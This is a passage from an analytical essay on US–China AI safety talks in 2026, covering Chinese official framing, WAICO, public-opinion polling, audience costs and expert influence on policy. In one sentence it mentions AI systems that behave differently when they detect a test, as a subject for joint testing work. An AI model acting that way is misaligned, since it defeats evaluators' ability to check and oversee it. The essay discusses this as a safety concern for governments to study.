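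His later behaviour fits this explanation. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, Amodei (2026) called for American laws that would require testing, embedded evaluators and "speed limits" on AI that improves itself. He also welcomed the incident channel with China, while repeating that the United States should keep its export controls. If safety were only a pretext for holding China back, he would have had little need to propose laws that also apply to Anthropic. A cynic could answer that the leading company can most easily comply with strict rules, and that the evaluators Anthropic accepted in September do not alone slow anything down. The proposed speed limits are harder to explain that way, but they would take effect only if Congress passed them.

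The critics were therefore right that Amodei wanted to hold back Chinese AI, but probably wrong that his concern about safety was fake. Whether he was sincere may matter little to Beijing, because even a sincere proposal can leave China with fewer chips and a longer wait to catch up. Chinese officials could believe the warnings about AI's dangers and still refuse. The Korea Times reported that Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute asked what cooperation on safety would look like if Washington also restricted China's access to advanced computing. Amodei's answer is that governments can coordinate on one subject while competing on another, as the United States and the Soviet Union did in their talks on limiting nuclear weapons.

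Those talks also suggest a less provocative way to make the argument. In *Anthropic CEO's China framing may spook the West out of AI cooperation*, a letter to The Straits Times, the policy adviser Falcucci writes that countries may find it easier to agree on what they all stand to lose than on what each would gain. He doubts that China will negotiate after being called "authoritarian" and a "grave danger", even if export controls are justified. Softer language might have spared Amodei some of the anger, but the Global Times objected to his measures as well as his tone. An American proposal that combined a slowdown with some relief from chip controls would be a better test of the suspicion, because critics could not easily call it containment.

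## Support for cooperation and the idea of China as a responsible power

Chinese officials reject American plans to slow AI but want to be seen working with Washington on AI safety. They reconcile the two by describing cooperation as something two equals do for everyone's benefit. Polls suggest that most people in China distrust the United States but favour some cooperation with it. However, pollsters have asked mainly about trade and security, and no known poll covers the AI dialogue agreed in September 2026.

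### The official language

Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun called the new AI dialogue with the United States an "important pathway" towards AI that benefits everyone, according to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*. He was answering a reporter's question on the Monday after Xi's September visit to Washington. Guo described relations between the two countries in terms of mutual respect and reciprocity, and said the United Nations should be central to a fairer system for governing AI.

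This language helps protect the government from the charge of giving in to Washington. Reciprocity implies that China will do only what the United States also does. A central role for the UN, where China has a Security Council veto and developing countries are in the majority, implies that Washington and its allies won't write the rules alone.

Standing next to Trump at the White House, Xi said "we have both the capability and responsibility" to manage AI for good and keep it under human control. Roytburg (2026) points out in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* that speakers at the UN Security Council had used almost the same words about human control a day earlier. Trump had posted that morning that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China agreed. Xi could therefore appear more responsible than his host without criticising him.

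Chinese scholars make a similar case in the state press. In China Daily's *Experts see scope for China-US cooperation on AI risks* (2026), Zhou Bo of Tsinghua University said the two leading AI countries have a responsibility to discuss the risks and, if possible, develop common rules. His colleague Sun Chenghao distinguished competition over chips and models from shared risks, such as AI-assisted cyberattacks and loss of control over AI agents. This distinction is useful to Beijing because it lets officials discuss rogue agents without seeming to accept US chip controls.

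The official account also leaves out Bessent's claim that Washington proposed the system for reporting AI incidents. According to China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026), the Chinese Foreign Ministry said only that the two sides had agreed to set up a channel. Someone who read only the ministry's version would have no reason to think China had accepted an American request.

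American officials have sometimes made this easier by using language close to Beijing's description of itself. In his November speech in New York, Bessent said the two countries should show how major powers can combine competition with responsible leadership, according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026).

### From a Chinese initiative to a Chinese-led organisation

Xi announced the Global AI Governance Initiative in October 2023, about two weeks before China signed the Bletchley Declaration at Britain's AI safety summit. The initiative resembles other recent Chinese initiatives on development, security, civilisation and global governance. Smeltz and Dong's *Chinese Public Values Global Leadership More than Americans Do* links these initiatives to a softer tone among Chinese diplomats, who had become combative in the decade after Xi took power. More recently, Beijing has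 responded to Trump's disdain for multilateral bodies by presenting itself as a defender of the international order.

The World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) goes further, because it has members and a headquarters. China proposed it in July 2025, and 29 countries signed the founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026, according to Gokce's *29 countries sign agreement to establish World AI Cooperation Organization in Shanghai* (2026). Foreign Minister Wang Yi signed for China, and UN Secretary-General António Guterres attended. Twelve of the founding members are in Asia and ten are in Africa, according to AsiaOne's *29 countries sign agreement to establish global AI co-operation body* (2026). The others include Brazil, Cuba, Venezuela, Russia, Belarus and Serbia, but no major Western democracy.

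WAICO's stated purpose is broader than safety. EIN Presswire's *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026) describes WAICO as an independent organisation that follows the purposes of the UN Charter and promotes the "healthy, orderly development" of AI "in a beneficial, safe and fair direction". The description includes no limits on AI models. A government could join without believing that AI might escape human control or that AI development should slow down.

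To people in China, WAICO is evidence that other countries will follow their country's lead on AI. It also shows that China can help write rules without the United States, so someone who is proud of WAICO may see little need for a deal with Washington.

WAICO's members can also repeat China's complaints for it. Pakistan, a founding member of WAICO, warned at the Security Council in September that safety measures must not become "instruments of denial of technology". Roytburg interprets this as criticism of American chip controls, or of rules that would favour a few leading models over open-source ones. The complaint sounds less like Chinese self-interest when Pakistan makes it, although Pakistan is one of China's closest partners.

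### Why equal status matters

A safety measure can look like a concession or a shared duty, depending on whether both countries accept it. If China had to report its runaway AI agents to Washington but got no reports in return, people could reasonably see the rule as American supervision. If both countries had to report, it would look more like an agreement to warn each other of accidents.

Polling on trade shows that the Chinese public widely expects equal treatment. The Carter Center, an American non-profit organisation, and Emory University surveyed 2,506 Chinese adults between October 2025 and January 2026. *Chinese Public Expect to be Treated as Equals in Trade* (Zeller, Sexton and Liu, 2026) reports that 57% expected a balanced trade agreement with the United States, 29% expected Washington to make great concessions, and only 5% expected China to make them. In The Star's *Mainland Chinese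 see Taiwan positively, won’t retreat from US trade war* (2026), Nick Zeller said the Chinese public "understand themselves to be living in a G2 world", one led by China and the United States, and expect Americans to deal with them on that basis.

Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS) surveyed 2,000 people online in July and September 2025 for its *Chinese Outlook on International Security* (2025). Of those surveyed, 85% supported matching American tariff increases with Chinese countermeasures. The most common reason was to safeguard national dignity, ahead of protecting industries or gaining leverage in negotiations.

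People who think China is stronger do not necessarily want more cooperation with the United States. The Chicago Council on Global Affairs and the Carter Center interviewed 1,002 Chinese adults by phone between April and June 2025. *Chinese Public Wants a Balanced Approach to the United States* (Kafura, Smeltz and colleagues) reports that 61% wanted China to cooperate with the United States in some cases and limit its power in others, rising to 71% among those who thought the two economies were equally strong. Another 23% of all respondents wanted mainly friendly cooperation, compared with 32% of those who thought the American economy was stronger. Among those who thought China's economy was stronger, 25% wanted to limit American power, compared with 15% of all respondents.

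These differences suggest that being treated as an equal makes cooperation easier to accept, and that believing China had pulled ahead might make it harder. They don't prove that beliefs about strength cause views on cooperation, since education or age could affect both.

The public's idea of leadership also differs somewhat from Guo's. In the same phone poll, 90% wanted China to play an active role in the world, but Smeltz and Dong report that only 48% wanted it to share leadership, while 41% wanted it to be dominant. A dialogue between two superpowers is also hard to reconcile with a central role for the UN. So far Beijing can support both, because the dialogue is only an exchange of views. If the two governments began writing rules for everyone, China would have to explain to WAICO's other members why they had no say.

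### What the students said about cooperation

The most direct evidence on AI comes from the April 2024 survey of students at Tsinghua and Peking universities. Corvino and Li asked the students whether they agreed that AI "will be developed safely without cooperation between China and the United States". Most (60.7%) disagreed, 25.7% agreed, and 13.6% were neutral or uncertain.

A student could disagree with this statement without supporting cooperation. For example, a student who thought AI would be unsafe whatever the two governments did should have disagreed. A student who expected AI to be safe anyway might still have wanted cooperation for other reasons.

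At least 24% of the students must have doubted that AI would be safe without cooperation while also rejecting the idea that it could threaten humanity, since 63.7% of all the students rejected that idea. These students may have been thinking of AI weapons, misinformation or political tension.

The most popular answer also matched government policy, so some students may have chosen it for that reason (preference falsification). A simple calculation shows how much this could matter. Suppose a share p of the students truly disagreed with the statement and said so. Suppose also that a share f of everyone else pretended to disagree. The share who disagreed in the survey would then be:

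p + f(1 − p) = 0.607

The share of students who truly disagreed is p = (0.607 − f) / (1 − f), where f is the share of the other students who pretended to disagree. If f is 20%, p is 0.407 / 0.8, or about 51%. About 523 of the 1,028 students would then have truly disagreed, and 101 of the other 505 would have pretended to.

| Share of others who pretended to disagree (f) | True disagreement (p) | True agreement |
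|---|---|---|
| 0% | 60.7% | 25.7% |
| 10% | 56.3% | 28.5% |
| 20% | 50.9% | 32.1% |
| 30% | 43.9% | 36.7% |
| 35% | 39.5% | 39.5% |

The last column assumes that students who agreed and students who were neutral were equally likely to pretend. The majority disappears when f reaches about 21%, which is a fairly modest amount of pretence, but disagreement remains more common than agreement until f reaches 35%.

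The value of f is unknown because a false answer looks the same as a sincere one. A list experiment on this question could have estimated it, but Corvino and Li did not run one, and existing list experiments on loyalty to the Party cannot replace it.

Some evidence suggests that respondents were cautious when answering questions about foreign policy. Respondents to the 2025 phone poll named Russia and North Korea as China's closest friends. Yawei Liu, one of the researchers, said this "counters common sense in China", according to The Star's *What do ordinary Chinese think of US rivalry* (2025). The researchers thought that self-censorship and fear of being monitored probably influenced some answers. But students filling in an anonymous form about AI may have felt freer than people answering a stranger's questions about Russia on the phone.

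True disagreement could also have been higher than 60.7%. In April 2024 the government was about to hold talks with Washington but also denouncing its chip controls, and a student who wanted to sound patriotic could have said that AI would be safe without American help. People who tend to agree with any statement would also have made support for cooperation look weaker, because agreeing with this statement counted against cooperation.

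### Distrust and cooperation in wider polls

Larger polls cover more of the population but provide less information about AI. They consistently show that people distrust the United States but still want to deal with it. *Threat and Opportunity* (Zeller, Sexton and Liu, 2026) reports the Carter Center and Emory results on threats and common interests.

| Poll | Distrust of the United States | Openness to cooperation |
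|---|---|---|
| Kafura and colleagues, phone, April–June 2025 | 83% say it is not a friend of China | 61% want a mix of cooperation and limiting American power, 23% mainly friendly cooperation |
| CISS, online, July and September 2025 | 79% say it is trying to contain China's development and rise | Trade offers most room for cooperation, at 3.31 out of 5 |
| Zeller and colleagues, survey panel, October 2025–January 2026 | 73% see it as a threat to China's national security | 75% see common interests in trade, 71% in global security, 68% in technological innovation |

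People who distrust American motives can therefore still support some cooperation. Many evidently regard the United States as a rival that China has to work with. In the 2024 edition of the Tsinghua survey, CISS also found that people were hostile to the American government, not to ordinary Americans.

The 68% who see common interests in technological innovation may not support an AI dialogue, although they seem to be the closest group to its supporters. They may be thinking of selling products, doing joint research or buying American chips, and may want fewer restrictions on technology without having a view on AI safety.

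It is also unclear where AI safety would rank among subjects for cooperation. In the Tsinghua survey, respondents saw the most room for cooperation in trade, followed by exchanges between the two peoples, international security and technological innovation. They saw less in global problems such as climate change and public health. AI safety could count as security, technology or a global problem, so support for cooperating on it may depend on how the government presents it.

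Opinion can also change quickly. The United States and China announced a trade truce on 12 May 2025, while the phone poll was under way. The share of respondents who wanted mainly friendly cooperation with the United States rose from 18% before the announcement to 28% after it. By a rough calculation, the margin of error on this change is about seven points, so the change is probably real. Kafura and colleagues conclude that Chinese opinion responds to events in the relationship. Some respondents may instead have noticed that the government had become friendlier and adjusted their answers to match. If so, a successful AI dialogue could raise recorded support for cooperation more than it raises actual support.

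The tone of news coverage also seems to affect Chinese views of the United States. CISS showed some respondents positive, negative or neutral news reports before asking them to rate the United States out of 100. People who saw no report gave it an average of 41, compared with 48 after positive reports, 50 after neutral ones and 35 after negative ones. State media could therefore probably make cooperation with Washington more or less popular by changing their coverage. But respondents gave their ratings immediately after reading, so the experiment did not test whether the effect lasted.

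Polls by state media add little. During Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026, the state broadcaster CGTN (2026) reported a survey in which 87% of respondents wanted the United States to fully respect China's core interests and 68.2% considered equal dialogue the only proper way to settle differences. The questions closely follow official language, and the respondents may not have been Chinese. For a survey with Renmin University published three days earlier, CGTN (2026) had questioned 12,302 people in 39 countries. The Global Times Institute did survey the Chinese public in June 2026, but about cooperation with South-East Asia (People's Daily, *Chinese public widely endorses deeper China-ASEAN cooperation*, 2026).

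No known study counts or samples online posts about AI cooperation from the time of the May or September summits.

### Does support for talks extend to limits?

The student survey, the best available test, suggests that people who support talks don't necessarily support limits on AI. Although 60.7% of the students doubted that AI would be safe without US–China cooperation, only 35.2% supported a six-month pause on large AI systems, so at least a quarter of all the students had that doubt but didn't support the pause. The proposed pause was worldwide, so they were not simply refusing to let China stop while the United States continued.

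However, a pause is an unusually strict limit, and students might have accepted milder ones. Most of them wanted the Chinese government to regulate AI. Respondents to *Beyond Killer Robots* also strongly supported human control over decisions about life and death. But people can support regulation and human control without accepting limits negotiated with a rival, or American checks on Chinese companies.

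The wider polls suggest that many people would put China's access to technology first. In the Tsinghua survey, about 30% of respondents rated uncontrolled general or super-intelligent AI as a high or very high threat to China. It ranked 13th out of 17 threats, ahead of nuclear war at 25%. By comparison, 44% gave the same rating to efforts to cut China off from technology, and 60% to strategic competition with the United States. Someone with these priorities might well support talks on AI in the hope of getting better access to chips, but oppose an agreement that slowed Chinese companies.

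People also rarely chose negotiation as the best response to the chip controls themselves. When Zeller and colleagues asked how China should respond if the controls continued, 40% chose restricting exports of rare earths, metals that many high-tech products need. Another 35% chose investing more in China's own chip industry, 21% chose getting round the controls through other countries, and only 4% chose direct negotiations. Respondents were choosing the response they preferred most, so the other 96% didn't necessarily oppose negotiations. Some may also have seen rare-earth restrictions as a way to force the United States to negotiate, since China had used them in 2025 before the two countries agreed a truce.

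State media rarely ask readers to consider such trade-offs. A November article in Global Times (2026) presented AI cooperation largely as business. Its examples included a patent deal between Huawei and the American chipmaker Qualcomm, and Amazon's decision to offer a Chinese model to its cloud customers. The article mentioned shared technical rules that could limit what AI agents do, but not limits on how capable Chinese models may become.

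The dialogue hasn't tested public support for limits either. According to China Daily, Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment said at a discussion in Washington in October that technical exchanges could improve safety without immediately binding both countries to restraints. For example, experts could compare ways of testing AI systems that behave differently when they detect a test. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, another American think tank, suggested starting with limited information about AI incidents, some of it already public. Few Chinese citizens would have reason to object to either proposal, so a lack of opposition would reveal little about whether they would accept limits on Chinese AI.

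In a better poll, researchers would randomly divide respondents into three groups. They would ask one group about talks alone, another about equal limits on the most advanced American and Chinese models, and the third about the same limits combined with looser chip controls. If support was much lower for limits than for talks, but recovered with looser chip controls, people would probably be objecting mainly to losing ground to the United States. If support stayed low even with looser chip controls, they would more likely be objecting to the limits themselves.

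## How public opinion could constrain Chinese negotiators

Chinese public opinion probably does little now to limit what Beijing's negotiators can agree to on AI safety, because the government controls most of what people hear about the terms. Opinion could matter more if a deal openly held back Chinese companies or if Beijing seemed to be giving in to American pressure. Survey experiments on territorial disputes suggest that Chinese leaders can justify concessions to the public in several ways, but that people object when leaders back down under an American threat.

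### From opinion to policy

Public opinion limits a government's negotiators only if all of these conditions hold:

- People notice the issue.
- They oppose the terms.
- Leaders learn of their opposition.
- Leaders fear the consequences.
- Leaders cannot change people's minds, censor the topic or keep the terms quiet.

Few people in China are likely to have noticed the details of the AI dialogue, since Xinhua barely mentioned AI in its report on the September session. The government can also choose which foreign demands to publicise. The political scientist Jamie Gruffydd-Jones, who studied how Chinese state media report foreign criticism of human rights, argues that authoritarian governments pass on the kinds of criticism that make citizens feel they are defending their nation. State media could do the same with an American demand that a Chinese company stop training a model, but would find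 it harder to present a deadline for reporting runaway AI agents as a national insult.

It is unclear whether people would oppose the terms. Most Chinese respondents favour some cooperation with Washington, but no known poll has asked about the dialogue. The political scientist Jessica Chen Weiss found from five surveys of citizens, internet users and elites that Chinese attitudes on international security are more hawkish than dovish, and that internet users and elites were more hawkish still. But those surveys asked about matters such as military spending, American patrols near China and disputed islands, and people with hawkish views on these may not object to comparing safety tests with the Americans.

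Leaders would almost certainly learn of strong opposition. The government has reportedly employed more than two million people to follow and manage public sentiment, and leaders receive daily briefings about social media. But their picture of public opinion may be inaccurate. A small number of nationalists who post constantly can look like a majority, while people who quietly support a deal have little reason to say so. Censors also delete some of the evidence officials need to judge the public mood.

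Chinese leaders have less reason to fear opposition to an AI agreement than opposition over territory. They worry most about protests, and a technical agreement gives protesters little to gather around. *Harnessing the Masses*, a dissertation on Chinese opinion in international conflicts, found that nationalism during the 2012 dispute with Japan over the Diaoyu Islands (Senkaku in Japanese) reduced Japanese investment and China's imports from Japan. The dissertation treats this disruption as a tool that leaders can use against foreigners. People angry about an AI deal could likewise boycott American brands, but that would hurt American companies more than the Chinese leaders who signed it.

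The condition least likely to hold is that leaders cannot control the debate. They have so far kept the terms quiet, including any American role in proposing the incident channel. If people did object, censors could delete their posts, and state media could present the deal as Chinese leadership.

Beijing does not control what Americans publish, though. US officials may want to announce a Chinese concession as a victory, and Bessent described an agreement on military AI that the Chinese readout didn't mention. Some terms would also be hard to hide, because many employees would know if an agreement made DeepSeek delay a model or let American inspectors into a Chinese data centre. Secrecy would therefore work much better for an exchange of testing methods than for limits on Chinese models.

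All five conditions must hold for public opinion to constrain negotiators, so moderate doubts about each add up. If each had an independent 70% chance of holding, all five would hold only about 17% of the time. In practice the conditions are connected. A deal that visibly hurt a famous Chinese company would attract attention, provoke opposition and be harder to censor, so public opinion could have little effect on most agreements but a strong effect on a few.

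### Audience costs without elections

An audience cost is the political damage leaders suffer at home when people see them back down or break a public commitment. Voters in a democracy can punish them at the next election. In China, senior party members could turn against a leader, or citizens could protest and lose confidence in the party's claim to defend the country.

The political scientist Jessica Weeks argued in 2008 that authoritarian leaders can face audience costs as readily as elected ones if people at home have some way to punish them and disapprove of backing down, and if foreigners can observe this. Li and Chen (2018) report in *Public Opinion, International Reputation, and Audience Cost in an Authoritarian Regime* that Weeks also examined data on military disputes and found that countries were about as likely to respond militarily to threats from single-party states as to threats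 from democracies. If only democracies had audience costs, other countries should have taken democracies' threats more seriously and resisted them less often.

It is hard to say how far Chinese people can punish their leaders today. Xi removed the limit on presidential terms in 2018 and has strengthened his control of the party, so his colleagues would probably struggle to remove him over an unpopular agreement. Many respondents in Li and Chen's surveys were willing to express disapproval through the press, social media, government offices that deal with the public, or the National People's Congress, China's legislature. Complaining does not itself punish leaders, but Li and Chen think online anger worries the government because it could lead to street protests.

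Audience costs also depend on what leaders have promised. Beijing has threatened countermeasures against American chip rules, so accepting those rules quietly could look like backing down. Agreeing to share information about AI incidents would break no known public promise. Xi has called for closer coordination on AI safety, so refusing all cooperation would be harder to reconcile with that call.

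### Can Chinese leaders back down?

Li and Chen surveyed 5,375 Chinese adults in three rounds in 2014 and 2015 to measure how the public reacts when China makes an empty threat. In the first two rounds, 3,261 people read about a country that invades its neighbour. Some then read that China stayed out of the conflict. Others read that China threatened to intervene but backed down, after steps that ranged from a verbal threat to the use of force with Chinese casualties. They assigned these versions at random, copying an experiment that Michael Tomz had carried out in the United States.

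In this design, the audience cost is the share of people who disapprove after an empty threat minus the share who disapprove when China stays out. China doesn't help the invaded country in either scenario, so the extra disapproval comes from making a threat and not carrying it out. For a verbal threat, the mildest version, the audience cost was 5.6 percentage points in the first round, 14 in the second and 12 in both combined.

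The third round concerned a Chinese commitment to a UN peacekeeping operation, which resembles an AI agreement more than an invasion does. Respondents again disapproved when the government broke its word, mainly because they feared for China's international reputation. Public opinion could therefore help keep an AI agreement in force after Beijing had publicly signed it, even if the public had not cared whether it signed.

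A twelve-point change is large for an opinion poll, but it does not show that anyone would act on their disapproval. The respondents in the first two rounds had volunteered for an online panel and were younger, better educated and more urban than the population. They may therefore be more like the people who argue about AI on Zhihu than like the general public.

In *Authoritarian Audiences, Rhetoric, and Propaganda in International Crises*, Weiss and Dafoe (2019) tested how government statements during territorial and maritime disputes affect public approval in China. They ran two experiments, one with a hypothetical crisis and one that selectively reminded respondents of recent events. Respondents disapproved more of inaction if the government had explicitly threatened to use force. They approved of bluster, meaning vague threats that the government never carries out, so Chinese leaders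 can gain approval by talking tough if they don't commit themselves to anything specific.

Two messages made people more favourable to restraint. One linked restraint now to success later, and the other recalled the injustices that foreign powers had inflicted on China. Perhaps the second message assured people that the government shared their anger and had not forgotten its aims.

Concessions are harder to defend to the public than inaction because the country gives something up. In *Can China Back Down?*, Quek and Johnston (2018) used a 2015 survey experiment to examine whether leaders could make concessions more acceptable during a territorial crisis. They tested five strategies, in which the leader gave a justification for conceding or backed down in particular circumstances. Four raised approval of the leader compared with simply making concessions. The fifth, backing down in the face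 of American military threats, lowered it, especially among nationalists and hawks.

The table adds a possible AI version of each message. Neither pair of researchers tested these versions.

| What the leader does or says | Effect on approval | Possible version for AI safety |
|---|---|---|
| Promises economic sanctions instead of force (Quek and Johnston) | Higher | Answer chip controls with trade measures while continuing safety talks |
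| Invokes China's peaceful identity (Quek and Johnston) | Higher | Present an agreement as the conduct of a responsible power |
| Cites the cost of conflict to China's development (Quek and Johnston) | Higher | Argue that a serious AI accident would damage the economy |
| Accepts UN mediation (Quek and Johnston) | Higher | Have a UN body propose or host the rules |
| Backs down under American military threats (Quek and Johnston) | Lower | Accept limits on AI under threat of tighter chip controls |
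| Links restraint to future success (Weiss and Dafoe) | Higher | Say that talks give China time to develop its own chips |
| Recalls foreign injustice (Weiss and Dafoe) | Higher | Say that China will no longer let others write the rules without it |

Quek and Johnston conclude that if public opinion constrains Chinese leaders, American pressure meant to force a concession could make it harder for them to concede. This is probably the most useful finding for AI negotiations. A rule that Beijing could defend as its own idea might become unacceptable if Washington announced that chip controls had forced China to agree.

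### What carries over to an AI agreement

The messages that raised approval would probably work fairly well for AI cooperation too, because most of them do not depend on territory. People who value China's development can reason about an AI accident the same way they reason about a conflict over islands. Chinese officials already describe AI cooperation as responsible and want a central role for the UN, so they would not need a new argument.

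Gueorguiev finds in *Understanding Hawkishness in Chinese Public Opinion* that Chinese internet users are not sensitive to moralistic rhetoric, so the arguments Americans choose matter too. He suggests, for example, that Americans who want Beijing to condemn Russia's invasion of Ukraine should stress the risks to China's economy and reputation rather than a moral duty. On AI safety, a warning that runaway agents could shut down Chinese hospitals may therefore persuade more people than an appeal to humanity's common future. This is consistent with the finding about peaceful identity, since people can take pride in their country's character without responding to a foreigner's moral appeal.

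The bad effect of threats may also carry over, but probably in a weaker form, because chip controls do not threaten anyone's life and years of them have made new ones less shocking than a military ultimatum would be. Even so, a one-sided concession made while the controls were tightening would be easy to attack. In April 2025, *How to find a face-saving way out of the US-China trade war* (He, 2025) observed that neither country wanted to move first because a unilateral gesture could look like capitulation. If both announced the same AI rules on the same day, neither would have moved first. In experiments on the trade war, Chinese respondents approved of matching an American tariff cut, but their approval fell sharply when China moved first and the United States gave less in return.

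A technical agreement mostly lacks the other features of territorial crises. Schools teach children that disputed islands belong to China, and anyone can see on a map who controls them, but hardly anyone has learned to care whether a company must report an AI incident in three days or ten. Governments can also compromise more easily on a deadline than on sovereignty, and few people outside the field would recognise which side had given way.

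Inspections could be an exception, because American officials examining a Chinese model in a Chinese laboratory is much closer to a question of sovereignty. An agreement to stop training the most capable models could also become a national issue if people saw it as giving up China's chance to catch up.

Another reason for caution is that the survey experiments by Li and Chen and by Quek and Johnston date from 2014 and 2015, before the trade war and the main chip controls. Since then, people may have become more hostile to American demands, which would raise the measured audience cost, or less willing to criticise their own government to a pollster, which would lower it.

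### A limit on Beijing or a bargaining tool?

The argument that public opinion limits Beijing rests partly on these experiments and partly on the government's behaviour. The government spends heavily on monitoring and managing public opinion, which suggests that it cares what people think. *Harnessing the Masses* warns against exaggerating the state's influence over opinion, because citizens make their own calculations about a conflict and support the government only conditionally. But these calculations may also reduce public support for hawkish policies in some circumstances, giving leaders a reason to back down.

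Others think Beijing cites public anger to gain diplomatic leverage. Chinese officials often tell foreign governments that popular nationalism leaves them little room to compromise, although the party has extensive means of controlling opinion, as Asia Society's *Future Crises in the Indo-Pacific* points out. In *When and How China De-escalates in Crises*, Tønnesson (2023) examines three decades of Chinese behaviour in the South China Sea and elsewhere, and argues that China tends to back down when it risks a major conflict, while still using heavy rhetoric.

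Tønnesson's argument suggests that nationalism has not stopped leaders from retreating when the stakes were high enough. They may still have taken public opinion into account, using rhetoric to make retreat acceptable. That would fit Weiss and Dafoe's finding that people approve of bluster. If rhetoric is enough to satisfy the public, leaders can take its opinion seriously and still do most of what they want.

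The political scientist Robert Putnam explained in 1988 why a negotiator may gain by seeming constrained. He described diplomacy as a two-level game, in which negotiators bargain with a foreign government but also need acceptance at home. A country's "win-set", in Putnam's term, is all the agreements acceptable at home. The two governments can reach a deal only where their win-sets overlap.

Suppose Washington and Beijing are negotiating a deadline for reporting runaway AI agents. Washington wants quick reports but would accept any deadline up to 14 days. Beijing wants more time but would accept any deadline of at least 3 days. They can agree on anything from 3 to 14 days, and if they settle on the midpoint, the deadline will be 8.5 days.

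Now suppose Chinese negotiators convince the Americans that the Chinese public would reject any deadline shorter than 10 days. The possible range shrinks to 10 to 14 days and its middle moves to 12, so Beijing gains three and a half days by seeming to have less freedom. But if its negotiators claimed that the public would insist on 15 days, there would be no overlap and no deal, even though both governments would have preferred one.

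The tactic works if the Americans believe the claim, whether or not it is true. Chinese negotiators therefore have a reason to exaggerate public anger, and American negotiators have a reason to doubt them. American negotiators can use the same tactic by saying that Congress will never relax chip controls.

Public anger can persuade foreigners that China will stand firm, yet fail to win it better terms. *Chinese Nationalism, PRC Resolve, and Crisis Escalation* reports a survey of experts from the Indo-Pacific region, who judged a hypothetical crisis before and after the scenario added public threats from Beijing, online outrage and street demonstrations. Afterwards they thought China more likely to use force or economic punishment and less likely to back down. But the policies they preferred generally shifted against Beijing's interests. American officials who heard that the Chinese public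 would never accept AI limits might similarly conclude that negotiation was pointless and that chip controls were the only option left.

Both views of Chinese opinion can be right, because leaders may exaggerate a real limit. A claim that the public would not accept AI safety talks or the exchange of testing methods would not be credible, since there is no sign of widespread objection and the government could easily manage what little there might be. A claim that the public would not tolerate a one-sided halt to Chinese AI development would be much more believable. Chinese officials are not known to have made either claim in the AI talks.

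### How to tell a real limit from a claimed one

One good test of public opinion's influence is what Chinese negotiators would concede to keep terms secret. If they accepted a shorter reporting deadline in return for keeping it secret, they would be making a real concession to avoid a public reaction. If they refused the same terms as firmly in secret as in public, public opinion was probably not the reason. A preference for secrecy alone is weaker evidence, since governments like to keep security agreements secret for many reasons.

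Washington could also try to remove the supposed obstacle. *Untying Hands* (Quek 2021) examines disputes in which one state ties its own hands to strengthen its position and the other tries to untie them. In the AI talks, the Americans could let Beijing announce the plan first, or have a UN body propose it. If Beijing still said the public would not accept the plan, that claim would be less believable. Either step might be worth trying even if Washington doubted the constraint, because it would help if the constraint were real.

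Censorship provides less certain evidence. A government that feared a backlash against a planned concession would probably delete angry posts, while one that wanted to show that public opinion limited what it could concede would probably let them spread. *Authoritarian Signaling, Mass Audiences, and Nationalist Protest in China* (Weiss 2013) applies this reasoning to street protests. Protests threaten stability and are hard to repress, so allowing one shows foreign governments that Beijing is willing to take risks. Weiss argues that this makes a tough position more credible.

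Angry posts about AI would be a weaker signal to foreign governments than street protests, because censors can delete posts much more easily than police can clear a square. The government may also have other motives for publicising a dispute. Chubb (2023), in *Authoritarian Propaganda Campaigns on Foreign Affairs*, considers whether propaganda campaigns about such disputes aim to mobilise people, threaten foreigners, divert attention or pacify the public. An editorial against American AI policy could serve any of these purposes, so it would not show that leaders felt constrained by public opinion.

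The best evidence of whether public opinion constrains Chinese negotiators would be internal records, especially briefings in which officials told leaders that the public would reject particular terms. Outsiders are unlikely to see these soon, so it would be more practical to compare Chinese positions on terms the public has heard about with positions on terms that it has not, but that demand equally large concessions. If Beijing was flexible only on the lesser-known terms, public opinion would be a plausible explanation.

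### Experts and the writing of AI rules

Scientists, policy scholars, tech commentators and company staff may influence China's position on AI more than the general public does. They already know about the issue, and officials ask some of them for advice. They can also persuade officials or supply wording for rules, so they don't need to make leaders fear them.

Wording from Chinese experts can spread to the country's leadership. In September 2021 an expert committee at the Ministry of Science and Technology published ethical norms for AI that called for keeping it always under human control. Xi's Global AI Governance Initiative made the same demand in October 2023, as Sheehan points out. Xue Lan, who chaired the committee, also signed the 2023 paper in which Andrew Yao and Western scientists warned of human extinction.

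The party leadership went further in July 2024, when the Third Plenum, a meeting that sets economic and social policy about once every five years, called for a system to oversee AI safety. Its decision placed AI alongside food and drug safety, biological threats and cybersecurity. Sheehan infers that the leaders meant large-scale dangers to the public, not politically sensitive chatbot text, which the decision covered elsewhere.

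This sequence makes expert influence plausible but does not prove it. Chinese leaders were already saying AI should be "controllable", although the context suggested they meant national control over the technology. They also had diplomatic reasons to adopt the language of AI safety, since they feared exclusion from international rule-making. The experts may have supplied wording that leaders found useful for other aims.

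A network of these experts now has a formal role as the China AI Safety and Development Association, which began work in February 2025 and represents China in discussions with foreign AI safety institutes. The association brings together universities, state-backed laboratories and research groups under the industry ministry. Its leading figures include Yao, Xue and Fu Ying, a former vice-minister of foreign affairs. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) draws on dozens of interviews to trace how these people gained official support for it.

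Singer and colleagues think the government backed the association mainly to take part in global discussions, not because it deeply feared catastrophe. As of mid-2025, the association did not itself test models and had yet to turn its international work into strict domestic rules. It could still matter for the AI dialogue, because the Chinese officials leading the talks specialise in trade and need people who can say what counts as serious loss of control. There is no confirmation that the association's members are advising them.

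The influence of tech commentators is less certain. According to Duff's summary of Sheehan's wider work on Chinese AI regulation, academics, journalists and corporate researchers study international debates and bring ideas from them into rule-making. An article on AI Era could influence rules in this way, but nobody has traced a particular rule on catastrophic risk to such an article.

Journalists have probably influenced Chinese regulators on a more familiar problem than AI risk, the treatment of delivery riders. In September 2020 the magazine *Renwu* published a widely shared investigation into delivery apps whose algorithms pushed riders to meet dangerous deadlines. Rules on recommendation algorithms that took effect in March 2022 required platforms to protect the rights of workers whose jobs they assign by algorithm. Popular concern can therefore reach Chinese regulators through the press,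 at least when it is about working conditions and does not challenge the party's main goals.

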